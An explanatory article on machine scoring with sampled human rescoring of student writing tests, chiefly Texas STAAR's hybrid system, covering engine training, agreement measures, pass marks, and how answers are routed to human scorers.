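# Machine scoring with sampled human rescoring in school writing tests

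## Why school systems handed most essay scoring to machines

Automated essay scoring uses a computer program to mark answers that students write in their own words. American states have experimented with it since the late 1990s. Some public school systems now use it to give most of the scores on their official writing tests and send only a fraction of the answers to human scorers. Texas does this on the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR), the tests its students take every year from third grade into high school. Utah and Ohio have used machine scoring too. Australia considered it for the writing part of NAPLAN, its national literacy and numeracy tests, until education ministers turned it down. Texas has published the most complete technical record of the four.

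### What the test asks, and how people scored it

On a STAAR reading language arts test, which covers reading and writing, a student writes one essay and one or two short responses, according to the *STAAR RLA Content Development Update* from the Texas Education Agency (TEA), which runs the state's tests. The essay is an informational or argumentative piece about a passage the student has just read, and it must use evidence from it. Science and social studies tests also include one or two short responses.

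Scorers work from a rubric, the written criteria for each score point. The essay rubric allows up to three points for the development and organisation of ideas and two for conventions such as grammar, spelling and punctuation. The essay then counts for up to ten points on the test. Short responses have smaller rubrics. One English I question asked what a reader could infer from a paragraph about how artists feel about the internet's effect on their careers. A correct inference with evidence from the text earned two points, a correct inference or evidence alone earned one, and an answer that was wrong or had no basis in the passage earned none.

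A rubric like this leaves many questions open, such as how much evidence is enough. Teachers settle them using real answers, in a step the Texas Education Agency (2023) calls anchor approval or rangefinding. A committee of Texas educators takes answers from a field test (a trial of the question that does not count towards anyone's result), agrees on a score for each and discusses the reasons. The agreed answers, with notes, become training material. A new scorer studies the anchor answers, works through practice sets and must then pass a qualification set before scoring students' answers (Texas Education Agency, *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses*, 2023).

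Gewertz (2015), in *Thousands of Scorers Take On the Common-Core Tests*, described the same routine at a scoring centre near Columbus, Ohio. The testing company Pearson was scoring PARCC there, one of two tests that groups of states had built around the Common Core curriculum standards. Trainees spent two or three days preparing for a single third-grade mathematics question, and about 85% of those hired for third-grade mathematics passed the qualifying test. Supervisors then reread some of each scorer's work, slipped in answers that already had an agreed score, and spoke to anyone whose marks were drifting high or low. On the other test, Smarter Balanced, scorers had to match the agreed scores 70% to 90% of the time, depending on the question, or risk dismissal.

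Human scorers were temporary workers. Pearson paid them $12 an hour to start and expected them to score 18 or 19 high school English answers an hour. Texas essays went faster. Pearson (2013) reported an average of 38 an hour, or about a minute and a half each, though a handwritten essay could then fill no more than 26 lines. Finding scorers also took effort. Of the 37,468 people who applied to score the 2012 Texas writing tests, 4,169 ended up scoring an essay.

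Programmes differed most in how often a second person read the same answer. In Texas, two people scored every essay independently, and a third read it if their scores differed by more than one point. At the Ohio centre, one person scored most answers, and a second person read only 10% to check whether scoring was consistent. So at least one very large programme already relied on single readings and a sample of second readings when people did the scoring.

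### What a scoring engine is, and three ways to use it

A scoring engine is a program that predicts the score a human would give. *States Testing Computer-Scored Essays* (Trotter, 2002) describes an early one, Intellimetric, which Pennsylvania tried out between 1999 and 2001. Its maker preferred to have about 300 human-scored answers to each question. The program looked for patterns in about 76 features of these answers, including spelling, syntax and vocabulary. Engines of this kind generally give a new answer the same score as the human-scored answers it most resembles.

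The Texas engine, which is not a chatbot, uses the same idea and starts from about 3,000 human-scored responses. Chris Rozunick, who directs assessment development at TEA, told the San Antonio Report that the agency trains the engine on each question separately and that it cannot generalise from one question to another. Rubrics, anchor answers and qualified scorers are still necessary because people must properly score a set of answers before the engine can be trained.

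A school system with such an engine can divide the work in three ways, and the choice matters more than the software's name.

In one arrangement, a person reads every essay and gives the score of record, which is the one the student receives. The engine also scores the essay, and if the two scores differ widely, another person reads it. An engine error usually just causes an unnecessary extra reading.

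*A person and the machine both score every essay.* The system combines the two scores and brings in another reader when the scores differ widely. In its report on a writing pilot, the Texas Education Agency (2018) recommended further study of automated scoring and mentioned early conversations about combining human and machine scores.

Texas chose a method it calls hybrid scoring. An automated engine scores every answer on the English-language tests, and the Texas Education Agency then sends at least 25% of those answers to people, partly to check the engine and partly because some answers are unusual or hard to score. When a person scores an answer, that score replaces the engine's. For the rest, up to three quarters of the answers, the engine's score stands unless someone later requests a rescore. People score all answers on the Spanish-language tests.

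Only hybrid scoring saves much labour. It can work with 25 human readings for every 100 essays, whereas the old Texas method needed at least 200 and the Ohio centre's method about 110. Using the engine as a check or as a partner still takes at least 100, because somebody has to read each essay once.

The Texas Education Agency (TEA) compares the share of essays that humans rescore with the share that got a second reader when humans did all the scoring. The comparison is reasonable for how many essays get a second look, but the first reader is now a machine. A flaw in the scoring engine can affect every answer to a question, whereas a careless human scorer affects only the answers that person scores.

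### The pressures in Texas

As Trotter reported, supporters of machine scoring hoped in 2002 that it would cut costs, prevent a shortage of scorers and return results almost immediately, when schools often waited months for them. By 2015 the two Common Core tests needed 42,000 people to score 109 million answers. Joseph Martineau, a former head of testing in Michigan, told Gewertz that he worried less about the scorers' judgement than about finding enough good supervisors for them.

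Texas also changed its law in 2019, when the legislature passed House Bill 3906. The bill limited multiple-choice questions starting in the 2022–23 school year. The original wording, in the Texas Education Code's *Adoption and Administration of Instruments*, allowed at most 75% of questions to be multiple choice. The later wording, which the state's Fifteenth Court of Appeals quoted in *Morath v. Pecos-Barstow-Toyah Independent School District* (2025), applies the 75% limit to the available points instead.

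The sentence the court quoted only limits multiple choice, although the court took it to mean that written answers must make up at least a quarter of a test. A test can fill the remaining points with other formats, such as questions where the student types a single word. So the law pushed Texas away from multiple choice, but TEA had some say in how much writing replaced it. TEA put an essay in the reading language arts test at every grade. Previously, only grades 4 and 7 and the two high school English courses had one. José Rios, the agency's director of student assessment, told The Texas Tribune that the agency wanted to keep as many open-ended questions as it could, although they took "an incredible amount of time to score". The number of written questions rose six- or sevenfold.

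Students wrote about 15.8 million answers on the Texas tests in 2024, by the court's count. At Pearson's old rate of 38 an hour, reading each answer once would take roughly 416,000 hours, or three weeks of full-time work for about 3,500 people. At 20 an hour, the slow end of what Pearson expected for third- and fourth-grade English in 2015, it would take about 6,600 people the same three weeks. These estimates are rough because short responses take less time to score than essays and Texas spreads its tests over several sessions a year.

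State law requires TEA to report results within 21 days of a test. How much this deadline limited human scoring is less certain than the court's account suggests, because the Texas Administrative Code counts the 21 days from the close of the testing window and its rule covers "machine-scorable" assessments. People also scored the redesigned tests of spring 2023 without an engine, so all-human scoring was possible if the state was willing to pay for it.

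The Texas Education Agency estimated that human scoring would cost an extra $15–20 million a year, or about a dollar for each of 15.8 million answers. The Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* reported that it would also take four to five times as many human scorers as before. Mike Morath, the state's education commissioner, told legislators that automated scoring would be necessary unless they provided more money, and the court noted that they apparently did not. The agency announced the switch in September 2023 and first used hybrid scoring that December, in a session mostly for students retaking a test.

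TEA has given different figures at different times for what it gained.

| Reported by | Scorers in 2023 | Scorers in 2024 | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Texas Tribune, April 2024 | About 6,000 | Fewer than 2,000 (forecast) | $15–20 million a year (forecast) |
| The Austin Chronicle, 2026 | About 15,000 | Almost 10,000 fewer | About $9.8 million, net |

The second row comes from a TEA representative's statement to The Austin Chronicle. Neither article explains why the headcounts for 2023 are so far apart; the agency may have been counting different things. In both versions, the number of scorers fell by roughly two thirds. The later savings figure is probably the better guide to what Texas saved in the first year, because the earlier one was a forecast. That later figure works out to about 60 cents an answer.

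### What the scores decide

A low STAAR score in grades 3 to 8 does not affect a child's grades or hold the child back a year. Texas used to make promotion depend on some of the tests, but a 2021 law ended that and required extra teaching, called accelerated instruction, for students who do not pass. The Texas Education Agency's *Reporting for the Texas Assessment Program* (2026) still lists accelerated instruction and graduation as the decisions that test results inform.

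Graduation is the more serious one. High school students normally have to pass five end-of-course tests: Algebra I, English I, English II, biology and U.S. history. All but Algebra I include written answers that the engine scores. A student who falls short may still graduate through a committee that reviews individual cases.

Schools and districts have more at risk. Student results are a major part of the A–F ratings that the commissioner gives every campus and district, according to the Texas Education Agency (TEA) technical digest for 2022–23. Poor ratings can lead the commissioner to appoint a conservator or replace an elected school board with managers. After five failing years at one campus, he must replace the board or close the school. The Austin Chronicle reported in 2026 that TEA had taken over four districts since the previous October because of low scores.

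Averages therefore matter as much as individual marks. An engine that scores slightly too harshly may change little for most ten-year-olds, but the same small error repeated across a campus could lower the campus's rating. David DeMatthews, a professor of educational leadership at the University of Texas, made this point to the Chronicle, though he doubted that the choice between human and machine was the main problem. He worried more that officials would gradually stop checking.

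Other school systems had faced these questions before Texas did:

| School system | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Utah | Over many years | Long-running use of machine scoring for student writing |
| Australia | December 2017 | Education ministers decided not to use machine scoring for NAPLAN writing |
| Ohio | 2018 | Reports of zero scores on machine-scored writing |
| Texas | December 2023 | First use of hybrid scoring on STAAR |

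## How an engine is trained and approved

A scoring engine is trained on human scores, so building one starts well before the test it will score. Texas and Ohio use engines from the testing company Cambium Assessment, and both states have described how Cambium builds and checks them.

### From field test to first engine

The Ohio Department of Education's *Ohio's Machine-Scoring Process* gives a shorter account. After the usual field test and scorer training, people working for the state's contractor, Data Recognition Corporation, mark every answer once and then mark a random 2,500 a second time. If the two scores differ, a third person decides the score. Cambium trains the engine on 2,000 of these answers and holds back about 500.

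The 500 held-back answers test the engine on new writing, because a program can match the scores it was fitted to and still do badly on answers it hasn't seen. If the engine's scores on these answers differ from the human scores, Cambium adjusts the engine. This weakens the check somewhat, since answers that have guided an adjustment are no longer new. Ohio also has people score the first 500 answers from the live test, which played no part in building the engine. The state's description gives no numerical pass mark for either check.

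Texas follows much the same sequence and publishes far more detail, mainly in the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*. The spring 2024 reading language arts tests had 24 written questions in English, with two short responses and one essay for each of grades 3 to 8 and each of two high school English courses, which the results list as grades 9 and 10. Cambium trained an initial engine for each question on field-test answers. The answers for all eight essays came from a separate field test in 2022, and most of those for the short responses came from trial questions inside the 2023 tests.

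The 3,000 or so field-test answers behind the Texas engine went through two rounds of human scoring, as The Texas Tribune (2024) reported. Cambium removes answers that people had labelled blank, off topic or otherwise unscorable, and divides the rest into three parts:

- It uses 70% to fit the models that predict scores.
- It uses 15% to work out how to combine those models.
- It holds back 15% to test the result.

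Cambium would divide 3,000 usable answers into parts of 2,100, 450 and 450, each with a similar mix of high and low scores. The second part isn't needed for essays, because their combining rule is fixed in advance, but Cambium keeps the same division for simplicity.

### Features and paired models

Early engines like Project Essay Grade, from 1966, predicted scores from surface features such as word count, sentence length and punctuation, according to *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The Texas engine measures spelling, grammar, syntax, text complexity, paragraphing and sentence variety. It also uses features that reflect the response's meaning, but the Texas Education Agency does not explain how Cambium calculates them.

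Cambium fits two models to each of an essay's two traits, Ideas and Conventions, for a total of four. For each trait, Model 1 predicts the first human reader's score and Model 2 predicts the second's. Combining two models works best when they differ, because they are then less likely to make the same mistakes. On the held-out essays, the first and second readers' average scores were almost identical for both traits at every grade, so any useful difference between the models must come mostly from how Cambium built them. The agency calls Model 1 "the classical model", which in this field usually means a statistical model that uses hand-designed features. It does not name Model 2's type.

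For short responses, both models predict the final human score, meaning the score after an expert has resolved any disagreement. A logistic regression (a standard statistical formula for estimating probabilities) then combines their outputs.

### Combining two predictions into an essay score

The essay rule copies the procedure for essays read by two people. Adding the two readers' scores raises the rubric's maximum from three points to six for Ideas and from two to four for Conventions. If the readers differ by more than a point on a trait, an expert scores that trait and that score counts double.

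The engine's models do not output a single score each. They output a probability for every possible score. In this invented example, two models have processed an essay for Conventions:

| Score | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

To find the probability of a summed score, the engine takes every pair of scores that adds up to it, multiplies the two probabilities in each pair, and adds the results:

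| Summed score | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---:|
| 0 | 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 1 | (0.1 × 0.6) + (0.5 × 0.1) | 0.11 |
| 2 | (0.1 × 0.3) + (0.5 × 0.6) + (0.4 × 0.1) | 0.37 |
| 3 | (0.5 × 0.3) + (0.4 × 0.6) | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.4 × 0.3 | 0.12 |

The most probable sum is 3, so the essay gets 3 out of 4 for Conventions. Both models had 1 as their most probable score, and adding those would have given 2. A sum of 3 is more probable because a 1 from one reader and a 2 from the other is quite likely in either order, whereas two of the three combinations that add up to 2 include an unlikely zero.

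The most likely score in this example has a probability of only 39%, so the engine's score would probably differ from the human total. A separate confidence model flags doubtful scores like this one for human scoring. Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that the two predictions are independent. This is roughly true of two people reading separately, but models trained on the same set of essays may well make errors on the same ones.

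The engine repeats the calculation for Ideas and adds the two trait scores to get the essay's total out of ten.

### Retraining after the test

Texas first scores answers with the field-test engine, then rescores them with a refitted one. During the spring 2024 tests, which ran from 7 to 19 April, the field-test engine scored answers as they came in, while people independently scored a random sample of about 10%. A few days after testing closed, Cambium refitted every model using the sampled answers that people had scored by then. The new engine then rescored every response in the state, but any existing human score stood. People also scored any further answers that the new engine flagged as unusual or doubtful. Most of the final scores still came from the new engine.

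The Texas documents call this retraining "reprogramming". The Texas Education Agency says it retrains the engine because the new version reflects how students wrote, and how people scored them, in that particular test, and because it usually has more answers to train on. After a trial on the 2023 tests, the state's technical advisory committee recommended retraining, and the agency uses the retrained engine even when the field-test version performs well.

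Cambium did not have more data for every question, because human essay scores came back slowly. It retrained the short-response engines on between 5,394 and 23,129 answers per question, and most of the essay engines on 5,000 to 8,000. For the grade 10 essay it had only 2,515 answers, about 6% of that essay's random sample. That is fewer than the roughly 3,000 field-test answers The Texas Tribune described, so the only argument for retraining that engine is that the writing was newer.

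Retraining early also affects which students the engine learns from. The sample was random within the first wave of answers, but the districts that tested first and the answers that people scored first may not resemble the rest of the state. The agency wants to speed up human scoring so that it can retrain sooner, but it does not discuss whether the first wave was typical.

### Three measures of agreement

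The Texas Education Agency judges an engine with three numbers. The simplest is exact agreement, the percentage of responses to which the engine and a person give the same score:

Exact agreement = 100 × (responses with identical scores) ÷ (all responses)

The agreement rate can make a poor engine look good. On one grade 8 question worth a single point, human scorers gave the point to 67% of the held-out answers. A program that gave the point to every answer would therefore agree with them 67% of the time.

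Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) removes that advantage by comparing the disagreement that occurred with the disagreement expected by chance:

QWK = 1 − [Σ (i − j)² × Oᵢⱼ] ÷ [Σ (i − j)² × Eᵢⱼ]

Here i is the human score and j is the engine's score. Oᵢⱼ is the number of responses that received that pair of scores, and Eᵢⱼ is the number that would receive that pair if the two sets of scores were unrelated. Squaring the difference between the scores makes a two-point disagreement count four times as much as a one-point disagreement. The program that gives everyone the point would have a QWK of 0.

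The standardised mean difference (SMD) shows whether the engine is harsher or more generous on average:

SMD = (human mean − engine mean) ÷ pooled standard deviation

The pooled standard deviation is the typical spread of the two sets of scores, √[(s²human + s²engine) ÷ 2], where s is each set's standard deviation. Because the engine's mean is subtracted from the human mean, a negative result means that the engine gave higher scores on average.

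Suppose a person and an engine both score 20 answers to a two-point question:

| | Engine: 0 | Engine: 1 | Engine: 2 | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Human: 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Human: 1 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Human: 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 4 | 10 | 6 | 20 |

The scores match on 4 + 8 + 4 = 16 answers, so exact agreement is 80%.

For QWK, the top of the fraction is 4 because all four mismatches are by one point. The bottom is the figure expected by chance, calculated from the row and column totals. For example, 5 × 6 ÷ 20 = 1.5 answers would get 0 from the person and 2 from the engine by chance, and because a two-point gap counts four times, these add 6. Adding up all the possible mismatches this way gives 20, so QWK is 1 − 4/20 = 0.80.

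The human average is 1.00 and the engine's is 1.10. Dividing the gap by a pooled standard deviation of about 0.70 gives an SMD of −0.14.

If the engine had given a 2 rather than a 1 to the answer the person scored 0, exact agreement would still be 80%, but QWK would fall to 0.67.

### The Texas pass marks

| Measure | Short responses and single essay readings | Summed essay trait scores |
|---|---|---|
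| Exact agreement | No more than 5.25 percentage points below human-human agreement | No pass mark |
| QWK | No more than 0.10 below human-human QWK | At least 0.70 |
| SMD | Between −0.15 and 0.15 | Between −0.15 and 0.15 |

The exact-agreement mark comes from a 2015 study for the Common Core test PARCC, and the others come from a 2012 article by Williamson, Xi and Breyer on evaluating automated scoring. Texas applies all of them after removing answers with condition codes, which label blank, copied or otherwise unusual answers. Leaving in thousands of blank answers, which any program can score as zero, would make the engine look better than it is.

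Two of the thresholds for short responses depend on how often human scorers agree with each other. This is sensible up to a point, since no engine can consistently match scorers who disagree, but it also lowers the standard for vague questions. On one grade 4 question, two people gave the same score only 67.9% of the time, so an engine could have passed with 62.7% agreement.

Summed essay scores have no human comparison because the sum already uses both readers' scores. A comparison would need a second pair of people to read the same essays. Texas instead uses a fixed QWK threshold of 0.70 and sets no minimum for exact agreement.

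These marks are looser than the state's public description. In its December 2023 guide to the scoring process, the Texas Education Agency wrote that it requires the engine to agree with people "at the same rate human scorers agree with one another". The technical marks allow the engine to fall short of that rate by up to 5.25 percentage points.

Texas tested the approach before using it in live scoring. *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions and Facts*, from ESC Region 13, a regional centre that supports Texas school districts, describes a trial using human-scored answers from spring 2023. After the state had sent out the results, the Texas Education Agency had an engine rescore the answers. It compared the two sets of scores overall and for male, female, Black, Hispanic or Latino, and white students, and concluded that the engine met its criteria. The agency's *Hybrid Scoring Resources Available*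 (2024), a letter to testing coordinators, places the trial and its review before the first live use in December 2023. The letter announced the full study's publication in March 2024, about three months after live use began.

### Results on held-out answers in spring 2024

The held-out answers in the spring 2024 results are the 15% that Cambium kept back when it retrained the engines. On short responses, the engine matched the final human score 87.8% of the time on average, while two people matched each other 84.8% of the time. Average QWK was 0.86 for the engine and 0.82 for the people. Averaging the published figures by type of question shows how much the number of possible scores matters:

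| Short responses | Two people agreed exactly | Engine matched the human score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Eight one-point questions | 93.9% | 95.7% |
| Eight two-point questions | 75.8% | 79.9% |
| The grade 10 two-point question | 84.1% | 77.0% |

Of the 16 questions, only the grade 10 one failed to meet a criterion. The engine's exact agreement was 7.1 percentage points below the human figure, more than the 5.25 allowed. Its QWK (0.79, against 0.85 for human scorers) and its SMD (−0.05) were within their limits. The small SMD means the engine was not noticeably harsh or generous overall. It gave more 2s than people did (48% of answers against 44%) and fewer 1s (34% against 39%).

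Human scorers agreed unusually often on this question, so the engine had a higher standard to meet. The engine did worse on the grade 4 question mentioned above, matching the human score only 72.6% of the time, but it passed easily because the human scorers disagreed so often. For a student, how often the engine matches a human score matters more than whether it does so more often than two human scorers match each other.

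The Texas Education Agency (TEA) described the grade 10 result as close to the threshold. It may have been slightly closer than it looks, because with 1,919 held-out answers, chance could shift the gap by about two points either way. The question later passed on the complete random sample, and the retrained engine's scores counted. The thresholds therefore work as warnings, and missing one does not automatically rule out an engine. A TEA representative described a stricter process to The Austin Chronicle, saying that the state pauses scoring, reprograms the engine and rescores the affected answers if the engine does not match human scoring well enough.

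All the summed essay scores passed. QWK ranged from 0.83 to 0.88 for Conventions and from 0.85 to 0.93 for Ideas, well above the 0.70 minimum. The average scores were also close, with every SMD between −0.07 and 0.08.

Exact agreement on essays was much lower, ranging from 48.0% for the grade 4 Ideas score to 62.8% for the grade 9 Conventions score. Depending on the essay and trait, 6% to 11% of scores were at least two points away from the human total. QWK can be high when exact agreement is modest because, on a scale from 0 to 6, an engine can put essays in roughly the right order and still miss the exact score about half the time, usually by one point.

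The separate models did worse than the combined engine. Model 1 fell short of the exact-agreement threshold for Conventions at grades 4 and 10, and scored Conventions too low at grade 3. Model 2 scored Conventions too high at grades 7 and 10. At grade 7, Model 1 scored somewhat low and Model 2 scored high (SMDs of 0.11 and −0.21), while the summed score had an SMD of only −0.06. Combining the models offset most of both errors, as Cambium intended, but this depends on the models continuing to err in opposite directions.

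### The footnote about agreed answers

In a footnote to the short-response results, the Texas Education Agency explains that Cambium's retraining data "consisted primarily of responses in which the two human raters agreed". This made human-human agreement in that data falsely high, so the agency took the human-human figures for short responses from the full random sample instead.

It did not make the same change for the engine, whose agreement still came from the held-out part of the retraining data. That data consisted mainly of answers that people found easy to score, while human agreement was measured on both easy and hard answers. This mismatch probably explains some of the engine's three-point lead.

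Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that two people agree on 76% of the answers to a question, and an engine matches the final score on 85% of those answers and 55% of the rest. Its agreement would be 77.8% across all answers, but 85% on a held-out set containing only answers the two people agreed on. In Texas the effect on the average seems to have been small, since the engine's agreement on short responses was 87.1% on the complete random sample, only 0.7 points lower.

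The footnote also matters for what the engine learns. People are most likely to disagree about answers near the boundary between two scores, and an engine trained on few of these answers has less evidence of where the boundary lies. The confidence model is trained on the held-out answers, so it also has fewer difficult cases from which to learn what a doubtful score looks like.

Essays were probably less affected, because the two readers gave different scores to between 24% and 39% of the held-out essays, depending on grade and trait. The agency also says that it monitored the engine during the live test using separate estimates from Pearson, which did the human scoring, and that these showed the engine performing well on every question.

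### Language models as essay scorers

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, can score an essay using a rubric, without first being trained on thousands of answers to the same question. A school system would still need human scores to check the results.

Research has not settled how closely language models agree with human scorers. Li and colleagues gathered 65 studies, published or circulated between January 2022 and August 2025, that compared the two. Reported QWK ranged from 0.00 to 0.97. They did not average the results because the studies measured agreement in too many ways and some gave only their best result. Of the 50 studies that stated the students' level, only three covered elementary students, although Texas starts machine scoring in third grade, while 19 covered secondary students. The most common models were GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which are both now old.

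In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026) ran a test closer to American school exams. They gave 24,728 persuasive essays by students in grades 6 to 10 to five openly available models, without first training them on scored essays. A version of Meta's Llama 3.1 did best, with a QWK of 0.60 when the prompt included the full rubric and 0.53 when it gave only the scale. A much larger version of Llama did slightly worse with the full rubric, and OpenAI's larger open model reached only 0.30. None of these models would have met a minimum of 0.70, though the comparison is rough because the essays and scoring scale differ from those in Texas.

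The models had more trouble scoring several traits separately. On a set of essays by English learners, scored on six traits from 1 to 5, the best model reached a QWK of 0.32 and still averaged 0.66 points below the human scores. Models often scored grammar and conventions especially low compared with human scorers. Kucia and colleagues suggest measuring this gap on a small set of human-scored essays and adding it to the models' scores. That would correct the average, but it would not correct errors in how an engine ranks essays, because every score would rise by the same amount.

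Results from Estonia are much better. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) reports that language models scored national exam essays about as accurately and consistently as people did, and recommends that people keep responsibility for the final decisions. *Operationalizing Automated Essay Scoring* (2025), however, compared several scoring methods, including the language model GPT-4o-mini, and found that machine-learning methods agreed most with people. Differences in the essays, rubrics and models could explain much of the variation in these results. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) concludes that agreement is specific to the model, the prompt and the institution. A state could not safely adopt a language model based on another system's results, just as Cambium cannot use an engine trained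 on one question to score a different one.

A state can keep a trained engine fixed once it has passed its checks, but the supplier of a commercial language model may update it, and the new version may score the same essay differently. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a preregistered audit, treats this instability between versions as something to measure separately from harshness and reliability.

"ChatGPT is a generative AI software, the ASE (automated scoring engine) is not," a TEA spokesperson said in The Gatesville Messenger's *Texas will use computers to grade written answers on STAAR exams*. By this account, the engine does not compose text, but it could still contain a language model. Some language models, such as Google's BERT, can be trained on human-scored essays to output a score without generating text, and the agency has not named the type of Model 2. Ohio's description also fits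 an engine trained on scored answers to each question rather than a general model working from a prompt. It is unclear whether any other state uses a generative language model for official scores.

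## How responses are chosen for human scoring

People score at least 25% of answers on the English-language tests, as the Texas Education Agency promised for each grade, subject and course. These answers come from three separate streams: about a tenth of all answers, chosen at random; answers with certain condition codes, which label unusual answers; and low-confidence answers, whose engine scores seem least likely to match a human's.

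People check a quarter of all answers, a share the agency likens to second readings, but only some of these answers are chosen at random. In spring 2024 the random share was 9.6%. Most of the other answers were sent to people because of low confidence in the machine score.

### The random and condition-code streams

Before routing, simple rules automatically give a zero to blank answers and some other kinds of response, and nobody reads those. The random stream appears to take a tenth of the rest. That would explain why it covered 9.8% of short responses in spring 2024 but only 9.0% of essays, which get more automatic zeros. The stream supplies answers for retraining and lets Texas monitor the engine.

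Three condition codes send an answer to an expert scorer, according to the Texas Education Agency's report on that spring's reading language arts tests:

- *Out of vocabulary* means that too little of the answer consists of words found in the engine's training answers. The measure counts letters. If an answer consists of "the" and a meaningless string of 27 letters, only 3 of its 30 letters belong to a known word.
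- *Unusual scores* applies only to essays. Either the engine gave a very short essay more than the minimum score, or its two models gave scores more than a point apart.
- *Nonspecific* means that a statistical model predicts a human scorer would have labelled the answer unscorable.

Experts gave a wide range of scores to the essays with unusual scores. In grade 6, 48% of these essays got zero for Ideas and 7% got the full six points. Cambium could not use the nonspecific code for most questions because it had too few human-labelled answers to fit the model. The code flagged 532 grade 4 essays, about half of which earned at least one point for Ideas.

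In a March 2024 letter about the December tests, the Texas Education Agency wrote that answers with just a few words, repeated text, copied text or text in another language also went to human scorers. The spring report lists all of these among the answers that automatically get a zero. Either the rule changed between the two tests or the letter described it wrongly.

### How the confidence model works

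The engine's "confidence" is an estimate of how likely its score is to match the final human score. To build the confidence model, Cambium uses the answers that it held back from training. It marks each one 1 if the engine matched the human score and 0 if it did not. It then fits a probit regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome:

Probability of a match = Φ(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

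The x values describe patterns in the outputs of the engine's two models, and the regression estimates the weights, b. Φ uses the normal curve to turn the total into a probability, so a total of 0 means a 50% chance of a match, 1 means 84% and −1 means 16%. The agency does not list the patterns. A likely one is how evenly a model spreads its probabilities, since a model that gives one score a probability of 0.9 is usually more reliable than one that splits 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25 across three scores.

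Cambium converts the results to percentiles, and Texas sends answers below the 10th percentile to human scorers. This makes the human workload fairly predictable but does not set a minimum standard. In the random sample, the engine matched the human score on 98.2% of answers to the grade 9 one-point question and 72.4% of answers to the grade 4 two-point question. Both questions had the same 10th-percentile cut-off, although the engine's score for a doubtful grade 9 answer may well be more reliable than its score for a typical grade 4 answer.

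Essays have a separate confidence model for each trait. Cambium puts the two results on a common scale, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and adds them, so high confidence on one trait can offset low confidence on the other. Suppose the values follow a normal curve and an essay has −2 for Ideas, which is in about the lowest 2%, and +1 for Conventions. Its total is −1. The lowest tenth of totals would be those below about −1.8 if the two traits were unrelated, and the cutoff would be lower still if they were positively correlated. The essay's low confidence on Ideas would therefore not send it to a human reader.

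### Counting the routed answers

The grade 7 essay shows how the streams combine. The counts for this essay and for all 24 questions come from the agency's spring 2024 tables:

| | Grade 7 essay | All 24 questions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random | 36,876 (9.3%) | 926,506 (9.6%) |
| Condition code | 2,294 (0.6%) | 222,471 (2.3%) |
| Low confidence | 96,136 (24.3%) | 1,588,547 (16.4%) |
| All routed to people | 135,306 (34.2%) | 2,737,524 (28.2%) |
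| No human score | 260,126 (65.8%) | 6,952,864 (71.8%) |
| Total | 395,432 | 9,690,388 |

Each answer appears in only one stream, even if it qualified for more. Of the 260,126 grade 7 essays without a human score, roughly 28,000 received automatic zeros. The other 232,000 or so kept the score the retrained engine predicted.

In the introduction to its report, the agency puts the engine's share of all answers at 72.2% and the human share at 28.2%, which add up to 100.4%. The tables give 71.8% for the engine, and the agency uses that figure later in the report.

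The human share also varied by question, from 23.6% for the grade 10 essay to 37.5% for the grade 5 essay. For the three grade 10 questions combined, it was 24.7%, just short of the 25% that the agency had promised for each course.

### Why the low-confidence stream exceeds a tenth

Both the field-test engine and the retrained one flagged answers in spring 2024. If each engine flags 10% of answers and both flag the same 4%, then 16% of answers are flagged in total.

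This does not fully explain the grade 7 essay. Two lists of 10% can cover at most 20% of answers, but the low-confidence stream took 24.3%, not counting doubtful essays already in the random stream, so at least one version must have flagged more than 10%. Cambium sets the percentiles on held-out answers, so the cut-off flags more than 10% of live answers if they are harder to score. That could easily happen when the held-out answers come from a field test two years earlier, or are mostly ones on which two people agreed.

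The engine versions also assigned condition codes differently. The retrained version gave one of the three routed codes to about 95,000 answers, so the field-test version must account for most of the 222,471 answers in that stream. On the grade 3 two-point question alone, the field-test version seems to have sent experts about 20,000 answers that the retrained version would not have.

### What the human scorers do

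Human scorers do not see the engine's score. If they did, they might score closer to it, which would inflate the agreement between the two. Scoring blind also keeps the engine's scores from influencing the data Cambium uses to retrain it.

A routed short response normally needs only one person's score. A second person reads a quarter of these responses, and an expert settles any disagreement. Routed essays get the usual two readings, and an expert settles wide disagreements. Supervisors also reread a small number of answers. The human result counts whether it is higher or lower than the engine's score.

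Essays therefore take more human work than the 25% figure suggests. In spring 2024, about 29 of every 100 essays went to human readers. Those 29 needed 55 to 58 readings, depending on whether one expert or two people read each essay with a condition code, plus any readings to settle disagreements. Having two people read all 100 essays would have taken 200 readings.

### Testing the low-confidence flags

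The engine matches human scorers less often on flagged answers, as it should if the confidence model works. The figures below are averages across questions. The essay rows are averages of the agency's figures for both traits at all eight grades.

| Exact agreement | Random sample | Low-confidence answers |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Short responses** | | |
| Two people | 84.8% | 78.9% |
| Engine and final human score | 87.1% | 72.5% |
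| **Essays, single readings of a trait** | | |
| Two people | 66.5% | 54.9% |
| Model 1 and first reader | 66.5% | 52.3% |
| Model 2 and second reader | 70.6% | 55.2% |
| **Essays, summed trait scores** | | |
| Engine and final human score | 55.8% | 38.2% |

QWK was also lower on low-confidence short responses, averaging 0.61 for the engine and 0.69 for people, compared with 0.86 and 0.82 in the random sample. The engine missed the exact-agreement criterion on 10 of the 16 short-response questions. Of the 16 summed essay scores, 14 had a QWK below 0.70, the usual minimum. These failures are expected, because the answers were chosen as ones the engine was likely to get wrong. The Texas Education Agency treats the results as evidence that the flags find answers that are difficult to score.

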